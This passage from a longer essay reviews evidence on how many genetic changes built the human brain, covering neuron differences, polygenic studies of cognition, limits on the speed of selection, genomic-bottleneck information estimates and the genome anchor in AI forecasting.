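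The activity of FOXP2, the gene whose mutation disrupts speech in the KE family, also changed. Ma and colleagues found it active in microglia, the brain's immune cells, only in humans, and Jorstad and colleagues confirmed that it is more active in human microglia. Caglayan and colleagues found higher activity in two types of human excitatory neuron in the posterior cingulate cortex, but not in the same kind of neuron in the prefrontal cortex. If these changes affect speech, the two amino acids that changed in the human FOXP2 protein are only part of the gene's contribution to it.

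### Larger neurons with fewer channels

Two brains with the same cell types could work differently if their neurons handle signals in different ways. In 2013 Serena Bianchi and colleagues found that human neurons had longer and more branched dendrites than chimpanzee neurons in all four cortical regions they compared. In both species the prefrontal neurons were the most elaborate, so humans seem to have extended an existing pattern.

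Differences inside the cells explain at least some of this, since human dendrites also outgrew chimpanzee dendrites in the mouse grafts. Lancaster describes a mutation, found in people with autism, in a HAR that acts as an enhancer near the gene CUX1. The mutation makes the enhancer more active and gives neurons more dendritic spines. This shows that the HAR can influence spines, but not that its human-specific changes affected them during evolution.

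Long dendrites weaken signals on their way to the cell body. In 2016 Guy Eyal and colleagues estimated that the membrane of human upper-layer neurons stores about half as much charge per unit area as is usual in other mammals, which would help signals travel faster and further. Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found no such difference between human and rat neurons in layer 5, so the difference may be limited to some neurons, or the result may depend on the method.

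In 2021, Beaulieu-Laroche's team compared layer 5 neurons from ten mammals, from shrews to humans. Neurons send signals by letting ions through channels in their membranes. Across the other nine species, larger neurons let more ions through per unit of membrane, which kept the total for a given volume of brain about the same. Human neurons let far fewer ions through two major kinds of channel than expected for their size. The researchers suggested that fewer channels might save energy for other uses.

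This looks like a real difference from a scaled-up primate brain, but the ten species included no apes. Such recordings require living tissue, which surgeons remove from some human patients during brain operations but nobody takes from healthy chimpanzees. Chimpanzee neurons might also have few channels, in which case the change happened before the human and chimpanzee lines split.

### Which differences follow from size?

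Some changes that look like reorganisation would be expected in any larger primate brain. Jorstad and colleagues note that the number of synapses per neuron rises predictably with brain size across primates. In the human cortex, the areas that support complex thought and social reasoning expanded most, according to Harvard Griffin GSAS's *We're Not That Special*. But Tristan Chaplin and colleagues showed in 2013 that such areas also take up a larger share of the cortex in larger-brained monkeys.

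| Human feature | Would a larger brain predict it? | Evidence of an effect on cognition |
|---|---|---|
| More synapses per neuron | Yes | No direct test |
| Longer dendrites | Probably in part | Correlation with IQ scores |
| Stronger arcuate fasciculus | Perhaps in part | Damage disrupts language |
| Less active autism-linked genes | Unclear, may compensate for size | Losing a copy of some of them causes autism |
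| More oligodendrocyte precursors | Unclear | None |
| Few ion channels for the neurons' size | No | None, and no ape data |

The evidence in the last column comes from damage or from differences among people. In 2018, for example, Natalia Goriounova and colleagues found that surgical patients with larger dendrites in the temporal lobe tended to have higher IQ scores. *Genes associated with cognitive ability and HAR show overlapping expression patterns* reports that genes linked to IQ and education are more active in certain layer 3 neurons, as are genes associated with HARs. These findings are reasons to study upper-layer neurons further, but no experiment has shown that a human-specific feature of adult neurons or wiring makes an animal think better.

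Comparing only primates may never fully separate the effects of brain size from other causes, because humans have by far the largest primate brain. Jorstad and colleagues propose adding large-brained animals from other groups. If elephants or dolphins share a human feature, it probably comes with a large brain and can't by itself explain language.

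## Thousands of small effects: cognitive genetics since 2013, and how fast selection can work

Comparisons between ape and human brains rely on tissue from a handful of chimpanzees, but geneticists can compare the DNA of millions of people. Since 2013 they have found that differences in cognitive ability among living people are highly polygenic, meaning that they come from very many variants with small effects. This finding alone does not show that thousands of small changes also separate people from chimpanzees, because the variants that differ among people today are not the ones that everyone has.

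### Association studies

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) covers hundreds of thousands or millions of positions where people's DNA letters commonly differ. At each position, researchers count how many copies of one letter each person has (none, one or two) and test whether the trait rises or falls with that number. With about a million independent tests, the usual threshold of 1 in 20 would produce 50,000 false positives. Researchers therefore accept a variant only if chance would produce such a strong result less than 5 times in 100 million. Adding up the estimated effects of all the variants in a person's DNA gives a polygenic score.

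*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* explains that many studies use years of schooling as a stand-in for intelligence because testing hundreds of thousands of people is difficult. The Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, an international group, carried out the three studies of schooling in the table.

| Year | Trait | People | Variants or regions found | Variation that a polygenic score explains |
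|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Schooling | 127,000 | 3 | about 2% |
| 2018 | Schooling | 1.1 million | 1,271 | 11–13% |
| 2022 | Schooling | 3 million | 3,952 | 12–16% |
| 2018 | Intelligence tests | 270,000 | 205 | about 5% |
| 2026 | Intelligence tests | 490,700 | 620 | varies with the group tested |

The individual effects are tiny. In Campus Technology's *Education Attainment Genes Identified, but Power to Predict Outcomes Minimal* (2018), Daniel Benjamin, one of the researchers, said that even the variants with the largest effects predict only about three more weeks of schooling. If a fraction *p* of all copies of the genome has a certain letter, and each copy of it raises a trait by *a* standard deviations, the share of the variation it explains is

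2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*²

The standard deviation of schooling is about four years, so three weeks is 0.014 standard deviations. A variant with that effect, present on half of all copies, would explain about 0.01 percent of the variation. Explaining 12 percent would therefore take more than a thousand variants as strong as the strongest ones.

The latest study of intelligence tests is van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*. Most of its data come from UK Biobank, a large British health study with a reasoning test of only 13 or 14 questions. Over a third of the participants of European ancestry had never taken the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other variables. When they hid some real scores and estimated those too, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.46, compared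 with about 0.6 when the same person takes the test twice. The estimates probably also reflect some non-cognitive influences, such as social background.

Common variants together accounted for 16 percent of the variation in these scores, while twin and sibling studies attribute 60 to 80 percent to genes. Part of the gap arises because the test was short and unreliable. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* puts the share at 46 to 56 percent for childhood IQ, but its sample was only 6,495 British children.

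Rare mutations have larger effects than common variants, which usually change test scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare damaging mutations were associated with test scores, typically lowering them by a quarter to a full standard deviation.

### What remains within families

A variant can be associated with more schooling without affecting the brain. Parents who pass it on may also buy more books, or live in a region where the variant happens to be common and the schools are better. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies at random, so researchers can get around this problem by comparing siblings, or by controlling for the parents' scores and measuring how much the child's own score still predicts schooling.

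In the 2022 schooling study, adjusting for the parents' scores roughly halved the effect of a person's own score. The variation explained depends on the square of the effect, so it fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, or 3 to 4 percent. The drop seems to be smaller for intelligence tests. For the first UK Biobank test, van den Berg and colleagues estimated that common variants account for 21 percent of the variation within families and 23 percent in the population. The within-family estimate is imprecise because it rests on 4,749 children and their parents. So at least some of the many small effects on cognition are real.

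### Genes that have to work

In 2013 the biologist Gerald Crabtree, in *Our Fragile Intellect*, estimated how many genes a person needs for normal intellect. He started with the X chromosome, since men have no second copy to make up for a damaged gene. Mutations in about 215 of its 818 genes were thought to cause intellectual or emotional disability, and researchers had characterised 86 of the 215. These counts are about 26 and 10 percent of the chromosome's genes. The same percentages of all 19,586 protein-coding genes would be roughly 5,000 and 2,000 genes.

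Crabtree compares these genes to links in a chain, because damage to any one of them is harmful. Newer data suggest that the harm is often milder than a broken chain implies. Van den Berg and colleagues' results hardly changed when they excluded people with a recorded neurodevelopmental diagnosis, so many people seem to carry a damaging mutation in one of these genes and have lower scores without a disability.

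Crabtree also argued that weaker selection has let harmful mutations build up over the past few thousand years, and that people are probably less intelligent as a result. He didn't measure a decline. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* reports simulations in which a smaller number of helpful mutations with larger effects offset the harmful ones, but adaptation to a changing environment was 13 to 55 percent slower.

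Even if 5,000 is the right number, we can't infer from it how many genes changed during human evolution. Many of these genes do basic work in every cell, so chimpanzees need them too. Crabtree himself points out that a gene doesn't have to be specific to humans, or to the brain, to be essential for human thought.

### What a study of living people can't detect

A GWAS can only detect variants that some people have and others lack. Once everyone has a letter, *p* is 1 and the formula for explained variation gives zero, however large the letter's effect. For instance, the duplicated gene SRGAP2C explains none of the differences in people's test scores, because nobody seems to lack it.

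Selection also makes the genetic variants in living people a biased sample of the changes that once occurred. A variant with a large beneficial effect tends to spread to everyone, and one with a large harmful effect stays rare or disappears. Variants with small effects can stay at intermediate frequencies for a very long time, which makes them the easiest for a GWAS to find. Human cognition could therefore have evolved through ten large changes and still vary among people today because of thousands of small ones.

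Polygenicity does make many small changes more plausible, though. It means that mutations at thousands of places in the genome can slightly improve or impair cognition. That was probably true of our ancestors as well, so selection would have had many small differences to act on.

### Orr's mixture of large and small steps

Theory gives some idea of which effect sizes to expect. In 1930 Ronald Fisher described an organism as a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each trait, and the best possible organism as another point. A mutation moves the organism a random distance in a random direction. A very small move has almost a 50 percent chance of bringing it closer to the best point, while a large one nearly always takes it farther away. Fisher concluded that adaptation happens through very small changes. In 1983 Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance usually eliminates slightly beneficial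 mutations while they are still rare, which favours medium-sized ones.

Fisher and Kimura had considered a single step. In 1998 H. Allen Orr followed a population all the way to the best point and found that the sizes of the mutations that became fixed were distributed roughly exponentially, with a few large mutations and many more small ones. Early steps can be large, but only small mutations help a population that is already close to the best point. A follow-up simulation study, *Evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, found the same pattern under different assumptions about the effects of mutations.

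Orr's result doesn't fix the number of changes. In an exponential distribution, the largest fifth of the changes always make up about half of the total effect. But if there are *n* changes, the single largest one contributes on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

of the total. That is 29 percent for ten changes, 5 percent for a hundred and 0.7 percent for a thousand. A mixture of large and small effects is therefore what we should expect whether the human brain took ten changes or a thousand.

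The model also assumes the best point stays fixed. If it moved gradually, for example because tools and social life kept changing which kind of brain worked best, the population would never have been far from it, and large steps would have overshot more often.

### How fast one variant spreads

A new mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone. For an advantage of 3 percent, that chance is 6 percent, so about 16 out of 17 such mutations disappear. De Boer and colleagues' formula gives half this chance for the same advantage, because the result depends on how much family sizes vary by luck.

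A mutation that survives its first generations spreads quickly. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by about 1 + *s*. To get from one individual in *N* to all but one, the ratio has to grow by a factor of about *N*², which takes

2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

A variant with a 3 percent advantage takes 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations (some 22,000 years), to sweep through a population of 500,000. The human line has lasted about 240,000 generations, enough for 270 such sweeps even if they happened one at a time.

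The wait for the right mutation can be much longer. An effective population of 10,000 carries 20,000 copies of each DNA letter, and a particular change to a particular letter arises about once in 15,000 generations. If only one in 17 of these mutations survives, the average wait is about 250,000 generations, slightly longer than the human line has existed. The wait would have been shorter in a larger population. But evolution is very unlikely to have depended on one particular change to one particular letter. If a thousand different mutations would have been equally useful, one would have started to spread about every 250 generations. Many genetic variants affect cognition, which suggests that there were many useful mutations available, though probably few gave an advantage as large as 3 percent.

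### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a limit on how many variants selection can spread in a given time (reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers*, 1990). Selection works because individuals without the favoured variant die more often or have fewer offspring, and a species can sustain only so many of these losses.

In the simplest case, each individual has one copy of the genome and a fraction *p* of them have the favoured variant. The extra deaths in a generation are then *s*(1 − *p*) of the population. Haldane added these up from the starting frequency *p*₀ until everyone has the variant, and the total, in multiples of the population size, is

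−ln(*p*₀)

The total number of deaths doesn't depend on the advantage *s*, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. For a variant that starts at 1 in 10,000, the deaths add up to 9.2 times the population. The total is usually higher for species with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. He thought selection could rarely remove more than about a tenth of a population per generation, so one substitution would take 300 generations. That rate allows 800 substitutions on the human line.

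Those 800 changes would have to cover teeth, feet, skin and immunity as well as the brain. The human line has accumulated about 17.5 million single-letter changes, roughly 22,000 times Haldane's limit. Kimura argued that most changes are neutral and need no selective deaths. This resolves most of the apparent conflict but leaves open how many useful changes there could have been.

Haldane expected the conclusions to need "drastic revision", and they did. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, trace the main objections. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that had every favoured variant, but when many variants are spreading at once, no such individual is likely to exist. Warren Ewens compared the average with the best individual a population would actually contain. Among a million individuals, the fittest should be about 4.9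 standard deviations above average. If variants with advantage *s* become fixed every *n* generations, the standard deviation of fitness is √(*s*/*n*). Keeping Haldane's limit of a tenth gives

4.9 × √(*s*/*n*) = 0.1

With *s* at 1 percent, *n* is a little over 20 generations instead of 300.

John Maynard Smith argued that one death can count towards many substitutions if selection removes the individuals with the fewest favoured variants. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report William Feller's objection that Haldane had neglected changes in population size, and that accounting for them could greatly reduce the number of deaths each substitution requires.

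Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein kept the idea of a limited supply of deaths but did not rely on the ideal individual. Their limit depends on how many more offspring a population produces than it needs to replace itself. Felsenstein argued that if the environment changes too fast for these extra offspring to make up for the deaths selection requires, the population dies out rather than just undergoing slower substitution.

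| Limit | Generations per substitution | Possible on the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 300 | 800 |
| Nei and Felsenstein, with a tenth of deaths selective | 97 | 2,500 |
| Ewens, with a 1 percent advantage | about 20 | 12,000 |

All three rows keep Haldane's guess that a tenth of deaths are selective. Matheson and colleagues tested it on 517 varieties of thale cress, a weed, and found that between 8.5 and 95 percent of deaths were selective, depending on the growing conditions. A weed can lose far more of its offspring than an ape can and still replace itself, so these figures don't give a limit for humans, but they show that a tenth isn't a general ceiling.

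Favoured variants can also slow one another's spread. Two that arise in different individuals compete until reproduction brings them together on one chromosome. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculate that this interference allows at most one substitution per 200 generations in each centimorgan, a stretch of DNA in which chromosomes exchange pieces about 1 percent of the time. The human genome has about 3,500 centimorgans, so the limit is about 17 substitutions per generation, far above the other limits.

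The speed of selection therefore doesn't limit the changes to only a few. Haldane's own figure allows for hundreds, and the revised figures allow for thousands.

### Small shifts at many sites

These limits apply to variants that start out rare and spread to everyone. Selection can also change a trait by making many variants that are already common slightly more common. Imagine a thousand variants, each on half of all copies of the genome, where each copy raises a trait by 0.02 standard deviations. Together they explain 20 percent of the variation, similar to the figures for common variants and the UK Biobank test. If selection moves each of them from 50 to 52.5 percent, the average rises by

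1,000 × 2 × 0.025 × 0.02 = 1 standard deviation

No variant has become fixed, and no new mutation was needed. By Haldane's formula, raising one variant from 50 to 52.5 percent requires selective deaths equal to only ln(0.525/0.5), or about 0.05, times the population. All thousand shifts together require about as many deaths as five complete substitutions in the simplest case, though Haldane doubted that selecting several genes at once would save any deaths.

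If all thousand variants became fixed and their effects kept adding up, the average would rise by 20 standard deviations. Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up, and differences in test scores among people who can all talk may have little to do with what separates people from apes. Still, small effects could in principle add up to a very large change.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

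Researchers can now trace such shifts using ancient DNA. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 living people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common the variant was, after accounting for relatedness.

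They found 479 regions with more than a 99 percent probability of selection, typically with an advantage of just under 1 percent. Most of the clearest cases involve traits such as immunity. Variants linked to behaviour or mental illness were not significantly overrepresented among them, but their frequencies had shifted together by small amounts. Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12, and the score for schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

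The 0.74 is the change in the polygenic score, not in intelligence. A score that explains 5 percent of the variation in test results has a correlation of √0.05, or 0.22, with those results, so the predicted change is 0.74 × 0.22, about 0.17 standard deviations or two to three IQ points. The real genetic change could have been larger, because the score misses most of the relevant variants, or smaller, because the same variants may have had other effects in ancient societies.

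Migration is the most obvious source of false results. Farmers and later herders moved into Europe in large numbers, and if they had different variants, the averages would change without selection. Using a simple test, Akbari and colleagues found overwhelming evidence of a trend in height, but the trend disappeared once they allowed for ancestry.

The schooling result held up in two further checks. It appeared when the team used effects measured in East Asians, whose population history should not produce the same errors. It also appeared, though only weakly, with effects measured within families (*p* between 0.016 and 0.029).

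Even if selection was real, nobody knows what it favoured. For most of this period hardly anyone could read or went to school. The variants that raise predicted test scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The team found no trend in variants linked to brain volume. In Iceland, the genetic score for schooling has fallen over the past century.

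A polygenic trait can still evolve mainly through a few large effects, as skin colour did. The team had to remove 79 regions before the trend towards lighter skin disappeared, yet one gene, *SLC45A2*, accounts for 52 percent of the shift and the top ten regions for 75 percent. For test scores, income and schooling, they had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions. Recent selection on variants linked to cognition therefore looks much more evenly spread than selection on skin colour.

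These 10,000 years may be a poor guide to the previous six million. If selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, human populations should differ by many fixed variants, but they differ by only a handful. Akbari and colleagues think that selection often changes direction, or that farming and denser settlement made it unusually intense. David Reich, who led the work, told The Debrief that ancient DNA can't reach the period he considers most important, between one and two million years ago (*10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*).

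The distribution of effect sizes is still unknown for the changes that separate humans from chimpanzees. Song and colleagues expect most human-specific variants to have small effects, but they don't know how many had large ones. They suggest making the human and chimpanzee genomes in fused cells exchange pieces, which could show which stretches alter a trait and by how much, though this is still largely a proposal.

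## How much the genome can say about a brain: information estimates from 1995 to the genomic bottleneck

Selection had time to spread thousands of useful changes in the human lineage, but counting them doesn't show how much about the brain they could specify. Since the 1990s, a few researchers have tried to measure this in bits. Their estimates of the new genetic information for the human brain range from about 5 to 81 kilobytes, much less than a phone photo.

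### The genome in bits

The description length of something is the length of the shortest set of instructions that produces it. It is measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options and eight bits make a byte. A million zeros have a short description, "print a million zeros", while the results of a million random coin tosses need about a million bits. The length also depends on what carries out the instructions, because a machine with no print command would need extra instructions for printing.

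Choosing one of four DNA letters takes two bits, so a genome of 3.1 billion letters contains at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The useful part is much smaller. Under a tenth of the genome is clearly conserved, or less than 78 megabytes. In the unpublished manuscript *Information content of human intelligence and life*, Smith (2006) estimates that the DNA that codes for proteins or regulates genes contains only 12.5 megabytes.

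A full list of the brain's connections would be far too long to fit in the genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) assumes 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* describes as implausibly low, the list would be 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

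Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't arise for very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect would take about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals depend more on experience as the genome becomes smaller relative to the complexity of the brain. This prediction may help explain why people differ from worms, but it explains little of the difference between people and chimpanzees. The chimpanzee genome is about as long as ours and the chimpanzee cortex has about half as many neurons, so the genomic bottleneck is nearly as tight in chimpanzees as in people.

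### A list of edits

For the difference between the two species, the relevant quantity is the length of the instructions that would turn one genome into the other. Each changed letter needs a position and a new letter, chosen from the three alternatives:

log₂(3.1 billion) + log₂(3) ≈ 31.5 + 1.6 ≈ 33 bits

A thousand changes therefore take about 4 kilobytes and ten thousand about 41. The order of the changes doesn't matter, so an encoding that leaves it out could shorten the two lists to about 3 and 27 kilobytes. Describing a duplication by its start, end and destination takes about 95 bits, whether the copy is a thousand letters long or several hundred thousand.

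At 33 bits each, all 17.5 million single-letter changes on the human line, most of them probably neutral, would take 72 megabytes.

### Worden's speed limit

In 1995, Robert Worden asked how quickly selection can add useful information. His paper, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, measures this information by how narrowly a species' traits are specified. Worden (2022) gives two examples in a postscript. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit of information than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit.

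The limit follows from counting offspring. Suppose each pair has *N* of them. If the population stays the same size, two on average go on to reproduce, so selection can pick out a fraction 2/*N* at best. Each halving of the possibilities is worth one bit, which gives a maximum of

log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation

With four offspring per pair the limit is one bit, and with eight it is two. In most of the 1995 paper, Worden argues that sexual reproduction doesn't raise the limit, though he concedes that the argument isn't a rigorous proof.

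All the body's traits have to share these bits, and Worden, in *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence*, allots the brain at most 0.1 bits per generation. Over the 350,000 generations he counts since the split from chimpanzees, that gives 35,000 bits, or 4.4 kilobytes, which he rounds up to 5 and compares to about one page of text. He concludes that the human brain is mainly a larger and more powerful version of an older design. On this view, language must have grown out of abilities that other primates already had, and he thinks social intelligence is the best candidate.

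The 5-kilobyte estimate depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. In the postscript, Worden says only that the brain's share should be less than one bit per generation. A full bit per generation, over the 240,000 generations that earlier sections use for the human line, would allow 30 kilobytes.

Worden also uses the limit to argue against the idea that one mutation produced Merge, the operation that Berwick and Chomsky place at the centre of language. He calculates that if Merge needed 24 bits of new design, the chance that they would arise together in any one generation of about 10,000 people would be 1 in 2,048. But the 100,000 years that Berwick and Chomsky allow contain about 4,000 generations, so on his own numbers it should have happened about twice. Most new mutations are then lost by chance, but the calculation is still hardly grounds for rejecting the theory.

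### Is the limit real?

The physicist David MacKay reached a far higher figure in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, then the less fit half dies. Because sex makes new combinations, some children have more good positions than either parent, and the population gains roughly √*G* bits per generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain is about 10,000 bits per generation.

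Worden calls the model absurd because fitness doesn't add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and an eye needs many parts that fit together. This objection is good where selection builds a new organ, but weaker for traits like test scores, which geneticists predict fairly well by adding up thousands of small effects. MacKay's figure is still much too high for real populations, because nearly everyone has the same DNA letter at most positions, which leaves selection little to act on.

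A more general result came from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare what evolves under selection with what chance alone would produce, and count the difference as information. In a sexually reproducing population of *N* individuals, the gain per generation cannot exceed

2 × *N* × *C*

where *C* measures how much fitness varies. When selection is weak, *C* is about the variance of relative fitness divided by 1.39. Suppose fitness has a standard deviation of 10 percent in a population of 10,000. The variance is then 0.01 and the ceiling is 144 bits per generation, which adds up to 4.3 megabytes over the human line. That is for the whole body, but even a tenth of it is almost a hundred times Worden's bound.

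Worden's limit was too strict because his derivation left out chance. When selection is strong, much of it only makes a variant spread faster, without changing the final result. Weak selection on many sites is much more efficient. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 sites together held 88 bits, although each held less than a tenth of a bit. Selection on a highly polygenic trait would be similarly weak at each site and spread over many sites.

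The 4.3 megabytes are an upper limit. Real gains were probably far smaller, because much of selection only removes new harmful mutations, which preserves old information without adding any. But the theory no longer gives a good reason to think that the human brain gained only 5 kilobytes.

Tim Tyler's essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* adds that selection among sperm can change a population without any offspring dying. Tyler also accuses Worden of ignoring recombination, but Worden's paper discusses it at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, similarly tried to calculate an upper limit on the information in the whole human genome, and arrived at 25 megabytes. Computer simulations contradicted his calculation, according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*.

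Smith estimates the brain's new information without using a speed limit. He looks for the stage between DNA and an adult brain that holds the least information, and settles on the network of interacting proteins, which he puts at 2.4 million or 32 million bits depending on how he treats RNA splicing. He then assumes that 2 percent of this information accounts for the intelligence that separates people from other animals. The result is 6 or 81 kilobytes, but it is directly proportional to the 2 percent, which nobody knows how to measure.

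| What is described | Length |
|---|---|
| Every connection in a human brain (Zador) | about 460 million megabytes |
| The human genome | 775 megabytes |
| All single-letter changes on the human line | 72 megabytes |
| 10,000 changed letters | 41 kilobytes |
| What makes humans intelligent (Smith) | 6 or 81 kilobytes |
| New design in the human brain (Worden) | at most 5 kilobytes |
| 1,000 changed letters | 4 kilobytes |

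The last two rows measure different things, so together they don't show that about a thousand mutations made the human brain. Most of the 33 bits for a changed letter give its position, and selection doesn't have to supply that information. Hledík and colleagues count only two bits for a letter that selection has fully determined, and at that rate 35,000 bits would allow 17,500 letters. Worden also says that there is no simple relationship between his measure and the information in DNA.

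### Rules for wiring a brain

Zador thinks experience only partly explains how the brain gets the connections that the genome can't list, because many animals can do a great deal before they have had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

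Zador concludes that the genome contains rules for wiring the brain. A rule can be much shorter than a list of the connections it produces. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The cortex may be wired partly this way. Many neuroscientists suspect that it repeats one basic circuit with small variations, and its visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring.

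The bottleneck may be useful, because a short set of rules has no room for details that matter in only one situation, so it should favour wiring that works in many. Zador points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so evolution could have given us a longer one. But adding DNA is much easier than keeping it useful, because every functional letter can mutate and selection has to keep removing the harmful versions. The lungfish therefore doesn't show that a brain could easily have had far more detailed instructions.

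But a grid can't recognise a face or dig a burrow. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules can also produce a network that performs a difficult task. They used two artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The large network represents the brain and performs the task, while the small one represents the genome.

The small network sets the connections of the large one without receiving any of the task's data. In the first experiment, every unit in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, a little like the molecules on a neuron's surface that help other neurons find it. The small network took the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced the whole large network.

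The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small one to approximate the resulting connections, and then used the small one to build a new large network. They repeated this cycle 500 times. The table shows how well the newly built large network performed before any further training. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

| Task | Size of large network relative to small one | Correct when newly built | Correct after ordinary full training |
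|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

For the digits, 1,973 numbers in the small network replaced 636,010 in the large one. Shuffling the connections reduced the score to chance, so the small network had captured more than the typical range of connection strengths. In a video game, the large network still played almost perfectly from the start when it was about 3,500 times the size of the small one.

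The evidence that compression favours generally useful wiring is mixed. A network built to classify digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. For a network built to classify photographs, the researchers passed only the first two layers through the bottleneck and then trained the network on house numbers. It learned faster than a network that received the same two layers uncompressed. Passing on the last two layers slowed learning. The compressed networks generally had a head start but did not learn any faster from there.

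These experiments show that short rules can specify a skill, but not that evolution could produce those rules. The experiments passed what each large network learned directly to the next small one, whereas animals can't write their experience into their genes. The compression is also modest compared with the brain's factor of 600,000. However, the rules needn't grow much as the network grows, because each unit's label needs only one more binary digit when the number of units doubles.

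Later work has extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the small network gives only the probabilities of different connection strengths, because real development is partly random. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used networks made of modules whose signals loop back. The networks built through a bottleneck had much simpler connections than directly trained ones but performed as well, and their advantage grew with the difficulty of the task and the size of the modules.

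### What the rules might specify

Researchers disagree about what the genome uses its limited capacity to encode. One possibility is a compact learning algorithm, which would let the brain acquire most of its abilities from experience. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies this idea to artificial networks by evolving a small set of rules for how connections change during learning. If the cortex works this way, humans might have the same algorithm as chimpanzees, with more neurons and a longer childhood in which to learn.

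Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, accepts much of this for the cortex but argues that the genome also specifies a large and complicated set of innate drives. In a 2022 series of essays, he places these drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and argues that they steer what the rest of the brain learns. On this view, an important human change could be a stronger interest in other people, which would fit the finding that toddlers copied demonstrators much more readily than apes did. Most of the tissue comparisons in earlier sections were of the cortex and would have missed such a change.

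In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney compare the genome to a generative model and reject the idea that it is a blueprint or program. A generative model is a kind of AI system that turns a compressed code into a complete image, and no part of the code corresponds to one part of the image. Similarly, they argue, DNA sets the properties of proteins and how strongly they attach to enhancers, and the organism emerges from all of these acting together during development.

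Their view fits the genetics best, since one gene usually affects many traits and one trait depends on many genes. It also makes the changes harder to count, because if each one slightly alters many features of the brain, there may be no separate list of mutations for language or social learning. The three views can all be partly true, since a generative model could produce both a learning algorithm and a set of drives.

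### The genome anchor

Forecasts of AI have also used the genome's size. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She based her estimates on several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The genome anchor treats evolution as a training process that had to find the right genome. It assumes that the AI system would need about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, and would get feedback on their values only after long stretches of experience. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent.

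Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that no biological quantity can predict what AI will need. Even someone who accepts biological anchors could doubt the one that equates a byte of DNA with a neural network parameter. A byte of DNA works only through cells that already have the machinery to build an animal, and nothing suggests that it does as much as a parameter. Most of the genome also seems to do nothing. Large language models have many more parameters than the genome has bytes, but they learn them directly from data, so they don't test the assumption.

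The anchor concerns the whole genome, which is about as long in chimpanzees as in humans, so it can't show whether the last step to human intelligence was large or small.

### Why a few bits can change a great deal

Suppose the genome stored the number of times the brain's first cells double as a binary number. Raising it from 36 to 37 would change one digit, from 100100 to 100101, and give the cortex about 8 billion more neurons. If each had a thousand synapses, a list of their connections would take up some 37 million megabytes. One bit is enough because the cells already have instructions for dividing, migrating and forming synapses, which also apply to the extra neurons.

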